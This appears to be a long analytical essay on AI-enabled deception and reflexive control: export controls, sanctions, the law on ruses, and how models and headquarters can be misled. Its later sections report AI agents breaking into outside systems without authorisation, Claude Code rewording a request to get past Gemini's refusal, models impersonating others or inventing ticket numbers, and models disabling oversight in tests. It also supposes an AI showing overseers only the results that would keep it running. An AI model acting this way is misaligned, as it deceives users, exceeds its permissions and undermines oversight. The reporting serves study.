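In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". They defined it by what it does to a computer, such as evading security monitoring and either extracting data or changing how a program runs. They listed the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but deliberately left the software itself uncontrolled.

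Security researchers do much the same things to find flaws and get them repaired, and they often work with colleagues in other countries. When BIS proposed its version of the control in May 2015, Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. A rule can define intrusion software by its technical features, but it would be harder to write one for false reports, which can contain exactly the same words as true ones.

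The 2013 agreement also covered equipment that monitors internet traffic on a national scale, searches it for particular people and maps their contacts, but it exempted systems designed for marketing. BIS similarly exempted commercial recommender systems in 2026. These exemptions are sensible for trade, but companies such as GoLaxy reportedly profile politicians with data and methods similar to those used in marketing.

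Governments have had more success against particular surveillance companies than against categories of software. In October 2019 BIS restricted American exports to the Chinese firms Hikvision and SenseTime, among others, for their part in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. In November 2021 it also restricted exports to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. BIS had to establish what those companies did, but it did not need a definition that separated every spying tool from every legitimate one.

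China has put export controls on a technology closer to persuasion. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added "personalised information push services" based on data analysis to its list of technologies that need an export licence. The listing gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. It worked because one Chinese company owned the algorithm and a buyer wanted a copy. The listing was also a move in a trade dispute. TikTok could still show recommendations to foreign users, because doing so did not require transferring the algorithm.

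### Four questions for each ability

These precedents suggest four things to ask about any proposed control. The table applies them to the four abilities.

| Ability | Can a law define the item? | Can it separate the item from ordinary use? | Do a few suppliers control it? | Can officials see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the target | Poorly, since any model and a file about a person will do | No, because pollsters and diplomats use the same methods | Only for private data about the person | Rarely, because a forecast can stay in one office |
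| Fabricating evidence | Partly, for imitations of a real person's voice or face | Partly, because films and satire need exceptions | No | Often for public fakes, seldom for private ones |
| Persuading in conversation | Only by a test score | No | For the strongest models, but not for adequate ones | Only the company hosting the model can see it |
| Misleading machines | Partly, for specialised attack software | Poorly, because security testers need it | No | Only if the target audits its software |

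The test score is the weakest of these definitions. BIS could set a threshold for persuasiveness, much as it once set one for training operations. But Dementaviciute and colleagues found that existing persuasion tests rank the same models very differently. A model can also score low because it refuses to manipulate people. A threshold based on such a test could leave a capable model uncontrolled, and an enemy might later find a way past its refusals.

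Imitating a living official is easier to describe. A law could require a licence for a service that clones a foreign minister's voice without consent, and this would affect few legitimate customers. But the same software can clone an actor's voice, and it already circulates freely. The users of such tools are also scattered. Bern describes the AI-altered videos of Ukrainian towns as apparently a grassroots effort by several Russian military bloggers and some soldiers. Export officers have no shipment to stop when a soldier alters a video on a laptop in occupied Ukraine.

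### Five places to apply a control

Chips are the easiest item to control because they are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and a law can define them by their speed. Breaches are still hard to detect when customers rent chips instead of buying them. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips.

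The larger difficulty is that influence work needs few chips. World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* reports that Russia can't make the advanced chips that leading models need and relies on smuggled or Chinese parts. It says this has done little to limit the Kremlin's wider ambitions, because the Kremlin has turned to information operations, where shortages matter far less. Chip controls might still delay the training of a much stronger model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that more efficient methods increasingly make up for this, citing DeepSeek's competitive open-weight models.

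Export controls on model weights can work only while the developer keeps the weights secret on its own servers, where a thief would have to break in to get them. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them across borders undetected. The January 2025 rule therefore excluded public weights. A ban on publishing them would be much more drastic. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to verify their users' identities, and would do little about domestic misuse.

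Hosted access, in which the model stays on the company's servers and users send it requests, allows the closest supervision because the company sees every request and can cut off a user within minutes. Inspecting a shipment of chips doesn't reveal what the buyer will ask a model to write. But a legal ban on foreign users can be clumsy, as in June 2026, when it also shut out Americans. A narrower rule could require companies to refuse listed customers and report attempts to deceive foreign officials. Companies would then need to check suspicious users rather than everyone's nationality.

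Specialised influence services are a more natural target for export controls than general models. A government could restrict a company that creates false identities for foreign clients or sells covert campaigns aimed at officials, because the contract describes the purpose even if the software is ordinary. The controls would bind only companies in countries that adopted them. They would not reach GoLaxy's sales to the Chinese state, although the United States could deny GoLaxy American technology, as it did NSO Group. Wassenaar is a poor forum for a common rule because its members, which include Russia but not China, decide by consensus.

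Data on officials could be the most useful thing to restrict, because forecasts and tailored messages depend on what the controller knows about the target. A commander's private messages, debts and medical history could show which argument will work. This gain is easy to exaggerate, since digital twins built from survey answers did little better than demographic profiles. But stolen or purchased data also help with blackmail and recruitment, so restricting them makes sense even if AI never becomes able to predict a commander's decisions.

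### Do open-weight models already suffice?

The case against further controls on models rests largely on open-weight releases. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* argues that a Chinese model capable of Russian-style cognitive warfare is now free to anyone. The British persuasion experiments support part of this argument, because a small open-weight model with a second model choosing its replies shifted opinion as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Controls on the newest American models would not remove that ability. Export controls also cannot recover models that others have already released, and Chinese developers do not need American permission to release more.

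On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it linked to the GRU. According to the Treasury, the centre had set up its own server for generative AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not block its work.

Yet other Russian operators keep using American companies' models. Tucker (2026), in the Defense One article *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, reports that Russia also uses US-built AI for cyberattacks and fake news, and that AI companies are raising the alarm while the Trump administration does not act. Google's threat researchers found Russian cyber groups using ChatGPT and Gemini extensively for malware and for lures to trick victims, according to SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026). Operators who use an American company's model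 risk exposure, which would make little sense if a free model on a private server worked equally well.

This suggests that hosted models still offer something extra, perhaps better writing or less trouble. But the extra quality doesn't necessarily win battles. The false fronts of October 2026 used ChatGPT, and nobody has linked them to a government's decision. Without it, the operators might have written clumsier articles and less impressive reports to their superiors.

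Export controls may also delay rivals' progress toward the frontier, according to a Just Security article on American and Chinese technological power, but they are unlikely to succeed where open-weight releases spread innovation around the world. A delay of a few months could be valuable if a new model were suddenly much better at deceiving a military staff, because armies could use the time to change their procedures. To recognize such a model, a government would need to run trials with officers, and nobody has published one. Without such a trial, BIS would have to guess which model to restrict and for how long.

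The American debate has meanwhile turned from exports to imports. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, they found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this adoption a security risk that would take years to undo, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Lawfare reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models.

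Barring Chinese models from sensitive work addresses a danger for headquarters, since a model that an opponent trained may have faults that only the opponent knows about. But the report also recommended building up American open models, and an enemy could download one of those too and rehearse a deception on it.

On this evidence, export controls on models would do little about forged text and mass persuasion, because adequate models are already public. Controls meant to prevent the use of models to predict individual leaders' behavior would be premature, because nobody has shown that any model does this well. Companies and governments would gain more by monitoring hosted models for attempts to target officials and by restricting known operators.

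### Sanctions, bans and customer checks

Sanctions freeze an operator's assets and forbid others to deal with it, so governments don't have to define which software is covered. Their effect depends on whether the operator needs anything from the countries that impose them. The EU sanctioned Moscow's Social Design Agency in July 2023 for a campaign that copied the websites of Western newspapers. In September 2024 the US Justice Department was still seizing web domains from the same campaign, 32 in all. A contractor whose clients, staff and bank are all in Moscow would lose little from a frozen account in Paris. Sanctions probably matter more to the foreign companies that rent it servers or register its domains, because they could lose their own access to Western banks.

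AI companies can act faster than governments by banning accounts. SC Media UK's *OpenAI disrupts Russian-linked AI influence campaign targeting Western audiences* describes one of several recent examples. A ban disrupts an operator more if the company finds the account quickly. If detection takes 30 days and the operator needs one day to open another account, the operator loses one day in 31, or about 3 per cent of its working time. If detection takes two days, the operator loses a third. But even fast detection might be too slow to stop a deception that needs five forged messages in one evening.

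Checking customers before giving them access would catch some operators earlier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary hostile to export controls, argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. But a listed organisation could still get an account through somebody else. The local people who apparently worked unwittingly for the Russian false front in Latin America would have passed an identity check with their own passports. Customer checks work better if the company also looks at what an account does, for example whether it keeps asking for messages in the name of a particular ministry.

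A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 already bars data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, from selling sensitive data on Americans in bulk to China, Russia and four other countries. The ban covers any quantity of data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent government employees, including soldiers. The lack of a minimum matters because data on one general may be more useful for reflexive control than data on a million voters.

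The rule does not cover information that is lawfully public, including much of what officials publish about themselves. GoLaxy reportedly built its profiles largely from social media, so it would lose little. Brokers inside the United States can also sell to an American buyer who passes the data on. In 2023, before the rule, researchers at Duke University bought data on American military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. Officials can reduce what is left to collect by limiting what they and their families post, which requires no agreement with any other country.

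### Ruses, perfidy and weapons

If governments still wanted a treaty against AI systems that deceive commanders, their first obstacle would be the law of war, which permits most military deception. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states that ruses of war are not prohibited. It defines ruses as acts intended "to mislead an adversary or to induce him to act recklessly", if they break no other rule and are not perfidious. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. This comes close to describing reflexive control. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its military manuals also treat ruses as lawful.

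Perfidy, the deception that the article forbids, is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by making him believe that he is entitled to, or must give, protection under the law of war, and then betraying that belief. Examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

AI doesn't change whether a deception is a ruse or perfidy. A forged report that both flanks have withdrawn is a ruse, however realistic, and so is a cloned voice that sends a brigade to the wrong valley. But it is perfidy if the same voice offers a truce to draw the enemy's officers out to negotiate where snipers are waiting. Forged Red Cross messages promising safe passage would also be perfidy if soldiers used them to set up an ambush.

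A treaty against AI-enabled deception in general would therefore ban armies from doing with software what they may lawfully do with inflatable tanks. Few armies would agree to it, because weaker ones often depend on deception, as Yugoslavia's did in 1999. The protocol also applies only to armed conflict. In peacetime, international law forbids states from coercing each other over matters that each may decide for itself, but lawyers disagree about whether secretly deceiving a parliament counts as coercion.

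Calling influence systems weapons would not settle the matter either. Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that more than a decade of talks in Geneva has not produced a broadly agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, even though most such weapons are physical objects. The US Department of Defense's definition covers systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A program that picks an official and starts writing to him selects a target, but "engage" in military usage means to attack.

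In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on wording for lethal autonomous weapons that requires the system to be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this is too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. A lie that draws a brigade into an ambush results in loss of life too, but any reading loose enough to include it would also include a decoy tank. Lundgren and Wood recommend writing definitions for a stated purpose and warn against definitions that serve a political aim. Britain once defined autonomous systems so strictly that it could declare it had no autonomous weapons. A state could similarly limit the term "cognitive weapons" to the methods its rivals use.

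An influence system may need legal review even if it is not a weapon. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law, and a system for deceiving enemy commanders could reasonably count as a means or method. Reviewers would have to ask whether the system can distinguish a ruse from perfidy. A model instructed only to get the enemy out of a building might promise a ceasefire without being told to, so its operators would need to forbid that promise in advance and check what it sends.

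Governments could more easily agree to protect a few kinds of message, such as surrenders, truce offers and Red Cross communications, by giving them authenticated channels. Both sides have a reason to want this, because once anyone can forge a commander's voice, soldiers who receive a real surrender offer by radio may think it is a trick and keep firing.

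## Where does the comparison between the doctrine and AI fail?

The law on ruses deals with one army deliberately misleading another, and Lefebvre and the officers who followed him thought of reflexive control in the same way. They assumed a single controller who has a definite aim, can name the target's decision in advance, knows the target well enough to predict it, and has some way to see the result. Even apart from the doubts about its record, the theory is a good guide to AI influence only where these assumptions hold.

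| Assumption | A crowd | A coalition | One commander | A machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller with a definite aim | Seldom, since many people join in for their own reasons | Sometimes | Usually | Only if someone planted the false data on purpose |
| A decision the controller can name | Only for a vote, a call-up or something similar | Yes, especially a refusal to act | Yes | Yes, but an officer may still overrule it |
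| Knowledge of the target | Averages only | Needed for one member to block action, for all to steer it | Incomplete | Good, if the controller has a copy |
| A way to see the result | Poor | Partial, through votes and statements | Often good, through troop movements | Good on the copy, poor in the real headquarters |

### One controller, one aim

On 13 April 2024 a man killed six people in a shopping centre at Bondi Junction in Sydney. For about 14 hours, social media accounts blamed an innocent university student. His name came up 72,000 times, often in posts defending him. In a paper on AI defences against such campaigns, van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) write that the disinformation "bore the hallmarks of a well-coordinated operation".

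Their own account of events is more complicated. A pro-Putin influencer living in the Russian consulate to avoid prosecution for assault helped spread the name, and early forensic work suggested that one antisemitic account belonged to a wider influence operation. But far-right accounts that had first called the attacker a Muslim also spread the name, and an Australian television news service repeated the false claim by mistake. Nobody has identified a decision that all these people wanted. Generative AI would let each of them post more, but it wouldn't give any of them control over the others.

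Even a state's own campaigns may lack a single controller. Mark Galeotti's *The Gerasimov Doctrine*, in Berlin Policy Journal, describes Moscow's approach as opportunistic, fragmented and often contradictory. Saíz Lasheras quotes another article in which Galeotti says diplomats, criminals, journalists and others mostly devise the operations themselves, hoping to win the Kremlin's favour. Saíz Lasheras objects that Galeotti overlooks the unified command centre Russia has had since December 2014. But a centre that coordinates the armed forces would not necessarily coordinate contractors. The Russian operators of the false front in Latin America, for example, may have wanted above all to please their superiors.

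According to HSToday's *Cognitive Domain Operations and the Limits of ‘Mind Superiority’*, at least four organisations take part in China's influence operations in the Philippines: the army's Cyberspace Force, the security ministry, the police ministry and the Communist Party's propaganda department. They share a target and a general objective. But if one tried to frighten Manila while another tried to reassure it, their messages might cancel out, and neither would know why its own had failed.

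### Coalitions, crowds and results

Ionov's warning that coalitions are hard to control applies when the controller wants the members to act together, but an alliance that acts only by consensus is much easier to obstruct. Suppose ten allies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of approving a joint response. The chance that all ten approve is about 35 per cent. A controller who lowers one member's chance to 50 per cent cuts this to 19 per cent, and has to understand only one government. The controller can also specify the desired decision in advance, whether a veto or a delay. Forged documents or a cloned voice would therefore be more useful for obstructing an alliance than for getting its members to act together.

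It is hard to know how a campaign has affected a crowd. *Rethinking Cognition in Cognitive Warfare* points out that analysts rarely know who saw which message, how often, or whether it changed people's beliefs or merely tired them. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, Cole Livieratos lists measurement first among four problems that the US military has never honestly confronted in its influence work. American psychological and information operations lost 74 per cent of their budget between 2009 and 2015, a cut that Small Wars Journal's *What Teaching Cognitive Warfare Taught Me About Cognitive Warfare* (2026) attributes to the lack of proof that they had succeeded. An AI system could count a campaign's views and replies much faster, but those counts would not show whether the campaign had changed anyone's beliefs.

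### A machine that takes planted data at face value

Lefebvre's theory is about opponents who picture each other's thinking. A language model that finds a planted article usually treats it as information about the world, without considering who wanted it to be found. In Leonenko's terms, its degree of reflex is zero. The deceiver only needs to know which sources the model uses and what it does with them.

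A security engineer who had never heard of Lefebvre would also ask what material an outsider can get into the system, who vouches for that material, and what the software may do without a human's approval. The answers lead to ordinary precautions, such as recording where each report came from. Adding Πyx → Πy to the analysis would describe the attack differently but wouldn't suggest another precaution.

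A model also lacks the stable filter that Leonenko had in mind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A general's habits may last for decades, but a model's response to a report may change with the instructions headquarters gives it. An adversary would therefore learn more by testing a close copy of the model than by studying its character.

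Models may still be able to judge a source. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 tasks, such as choosing the best of four second-hand listings when one was a scam. GPT-5, under hidden instructions either to help or to mislead, sent them suggestions. Without advice, the models averaged between 67 and 74 per cent success. Helpful advice raised success by an average of 19.9 percentage points, and misleading advice cut it by 40.6.

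But when the researchers asked the models to rate each suggested action before taking it, the models gave harmful actions negative scores on average and helpful ones positive scores. They could tell good advice from bad, but often failed to use that ability unless prompted. Robinson and colleagues then added software that turns the ratings into a running estimate of the adviser's value. This brought performance under bad advice back to about the unadvised level and kept most of the benefit of good advice. The study used few tasks, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But software that tracks whether a source is helping contains a simple representation of the other side, so Lefebvre's theory may become more relevant to machines as developers add such tools.

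The theory is already relevant to the officer who reads the machine's advice, because the officer has a doctrine, habits and an opinion of the enemy.

An incident in July 2026 comes closer to Lefebvre's definition than planted data does. According to Robinson and colleagues, OpenAI models undergoing security tests broke into another company's systems without authorisation. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack the outside company, but another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. The second agent supplied a reason and the first decided in a hurry, much as Ionov recommended, but no army wanted the result.

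### Deception with no controller

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of AI systems that deceived their users or other systems. In one case, Google's Gemini refused to help the coding assistant Claude Code transcribe a video. Claude Code reworded the request to say that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. In another, a user asked a model from the Chinese company Moonshot to start Claude Opus. The model failed, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. For months, the chatbot Grok invented ticket numbers and review queues for edits that a user had submitted to its online encyclopaedia.

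In each case, false information could affect what someone did next, as in reflexive control. But nobody had planned for Grok's user to wait for a review that would never happen. Claude Code had a goal from its user, but the user had not asked it to lie.

Researchers disagree about whether such systems deceive strategically. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) says that a system must be aware of its situation, pursue goals, and represent what others believe to deceive strategically, and considers documented examples enough to establish that models can do it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that models lied and disabled oversight in tests because openness would have limited what they could do, although nobody had trained them to deceive.

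Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more cautious. They reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible" and the evidence for situational awareness, one of the abilities such deception requires, "weakly implausible". These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Several independent experiments found deception, but in artificial settings, where the models may have been following patterns in the prompts. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show what the systems of late 2026 do.

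The military doctrine doesn't describe these cases on either view. If the model has no aim, there is no controller. If it has an aim of its own, there is little reason to expect a military one, and Komov's list won't help predict what the model will do next. Lefebvre's bare scheme could still fit. If an AI system studied its overseers and showed them only the results that would persuade them to keep it running, it would be the controller, X, and they would be the target, Y. But the system would need a goal and a picture of its overseers. The researchers dispute whether it has these, and the dispute can't be settled with Lefebvre's notation.

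The difference matters to a headquarters because it determines how the staff should respond. Suppose its AI adviser reports that a brigade has confirmed a bridge is intact, but the officers learn that the brigade sent no such confirmation. If the enemy forged it, the staff should trace the message and warn other headquarters. If the adviser invented it, as the Moonshot model invented its identity, a search for an intruder will find nothing, and the staff should stop trusting the adviser's account of its own work. Officers who have learned to look for a controller may start by searching for an intruder even when the adviser invented the confirmation.

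### Wearing down judgment

An attacker may also benefit without steering any decision. Pîrlogeanu (2026) argues in *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare* that frequent, unpredictable warnings of danger damage people's judgment even if they change nobody's beliefs. A warning sets off the body's alarm response before the reader has understood it. The body prepares to fight or run, but the reader has no way to fight the reported danger. When the danger feels uncontrollable, stress weakens the parts of the brain that hold information and weigh choices, so people forget what they read and put off decisions.

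Plauru is a Romanian village across the Danube from Izmail, a Ukrainian port that Russian drones attacked throughout the summer of 2023. On 4 September Ukraine said drones had fallen on Romanian soil, and Romania denied it. Two days later Romania's defence minister confirmed that there were drone fragments near Plauru. The villagers could not predict the next drone or do anything about it, and their own government had just reversed its account.

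The separate steps come from laboratory research, but Pîrlogeanu concedes that nobody has tested their order on a population. The argument also relies on null results. A study of Americans' Twitter feeds in 2016 found no measurable link between seeing Russian propaganda and people's attitudes or votes. Pîrlogeanu reads such results as a sign that analysts have measured the wrong outcome, but they are also what we would expect if the propaganda had no effect. AI could make alarming messages more frequent, but real drones frightened the people of Plauru.

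Komov's list also includes exhaustion and overload, but they make an enemy less predictable as well as weaker. In Small Wars Journal, Jeremiah Lumbaca, a retired US Army Green Beret who teaches irregular warfare, recalls a senior officer's objection that an overloaded commander might freeze, hand the decision to a subordinate with different weaknesses, or escalate. An attacker who needs the commander to make a specific decision, such as keeping a reserve brigade in the south, gains little from that unpredictability.

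### Chinese writing on the mind as a domain

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, introduced the term "cognitive warfare" more than a decade ago, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025). Its theorists now write of "cognitive domain operations", which aim at "mind superiority", an extension of the PLA's older concepts of superiority at sea, in the air and in information, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations*. In June 2020 a Communist Party journal republished an article from the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that calls the cognitive domain the ultimate domain of great-power competition. Chinascope, which translated the article in *PLA*, takes it as a sign that the PLA had begun research on controlling human brains. A theoretical article is poor evidence of such research and does not show that it works.

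Mind superiority is an ambition similar to air superiority, which an air force tries to maintain throughout a campaign and which doesn't depend on any one enemy decision. An analyst who looks only for a specific decision would therefore miss much of it. Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, examined *PLA Daily* essays on military theory from 2023 and 2024. The essays discussed cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion, and most of the practical uses of AI they described were in areas such as decision support and unmanned weapons. Takagi concludes that Chinese ideas about intimidating elites or directly manipulating senior decision-makers remain largely theoretical.

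Some Chinese work does resemble reflexive control. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* reports that in 2022 a master's student at a PLA university translated part of a Vietnamese book on military culture to improve cognitive domain operations against Vietnam. This fits Leonenko's idea of studying the enemy's filter. Jamestown calls the thesis direct evidence of planning, but one student's translation shows only an interest in the target.

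HSToday argues that an enemy's filter "can be fed" but that nobody can command a mind completely or permanently. Its best example comes from a classical Chinese novel, in which the strategist Zhuge Liang opens the gates of an undefended city and calmly plays music on the wall. The enemy general, Sima Yi, knows that Zhuge is cunning, suspects a trap and withdraws. The trick illustrates reflexive control well, but it works because Sima Yi is cautious, and only while he remains suspicious.

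### Attack and defence over time

The model that Rushing and colleagues published in March 2026 gives the defender a larger role. It is based on US Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the model, attacks can disrupt a single cycle within days or change, over months, what people find credible in later cycles. The model compares attacker and defender by their objectives, abilities and the effort they must spend.

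In a hypothetical case, an adversary wants to stop the country of Norland from ratifying an agreement that would give allied forces access to bases. After an ambiguous accident, the adversary spreads conflicting stories for 72 hours while the allies decide whether to pause their convoys and whether to blame anyone publicly. The adversary wins because it changes its stories faster than the allies can get a correction through legal review, and because inventing a claim takes less effort than checking one.

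Komov's list does not account for how quickly either side learns. Rushing and colleagues do, but they acknowledge that their case is notional, so the adversary won because they wrote the story that way. The measurements they propose are more useful than that result. For example, a headquarters could record how long it takes to confirm a fact and how often it reverses a decision. The 72-hour attack would also meet much of the five-part test, because ratification is a specific decision.

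### When every surprise looks like enemy design

Reflexive control can also mislead the people who use it to interpret events. The European Union Institute for Security Studies' *Smoke and mirrors* (2025) describes violations of Polish, Romanian and Estonian airspace as a Russian "cognitive trap", in which reacting too little or too much could encourage more reckless behaviour. This interpretation may be right, and it leaves room for a measured response. But if analysts count both weak and strong reactions as evidence of successful manipulation, almost nothing could prove them wrong.

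Surprise encourages this kind of reasoning. NDU Press (2019) gives the example of Reisinger, an analyst who wrote that Russia's forces were inefficient and ten months later described Russian actions as an effective and sometimes surprising mix of military and non-military means. Samuel Charap, whom Saíz Lasheras quotes, found a similar habit on both sides. Russian analysts knew their political system was brittle and concluded that the Americans must be undermining it, while NATO analysts knew the allies disagreed about threats and concluded that Russia must be planning to exploit the disagreement.

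Such reasoning does the most harm when governments apply it to their own citizens. Thomas reports that Turko and a co-author listed disinformation aimed at public opinion for reflexive control as one of the main threats to the state. A government that accepts this can treat a protest as an enemy operation and ignore the protesters' complaints. According to Berlin Policy Journal, Russian leaders saw the Arab Spring and the revolutions in former Soviet countries as American campaigns rather than popular responses to corrupt governments. Galeotti warns that Western countries make the same mistake when they blame Russia for political disaffection and even football hooliganism, and that calling domestic groups Moscow's "useful idiots" pushes them further into opposition.

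AI makes it easier to mistake a real grievance for foreign propaganda, because a foreign operator can add posts to any grievance with little effort. Accounts probably run from China have posted some of the complaints about data centres and electricity bills, but an official who dismissed all such complaints as Chinese propaganda would be wrong about many Americans. Countermeasures can also do harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that people feel censored when a platform removes their posts, and that manipulators can benefit from the backlash against flawed laws. After the Bondi attack, both main Australian parties backed proposed laws on misinformation.

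Used strictly, however, the theory discourages such mistakes, because it requires an analyst to identify which decision the supposed controller wanted and who had the authority to make it. The 72,000 messages about the Bondi student make the episode look like a major operation, but an analyst who can't identify such a decision should hesitate to call it reflexive control. A staff can also apply this test in advance by listing the decisions it will have to make in the next month and who could supply false reasons for each.

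This strictness has a drawback, because a ministry that watched only decisions would overlook the exhausted villagers of Plauru. It would have to measure their condition separately, and Pîrlogeanu proposes a falsifiable way to do so in a companion article.
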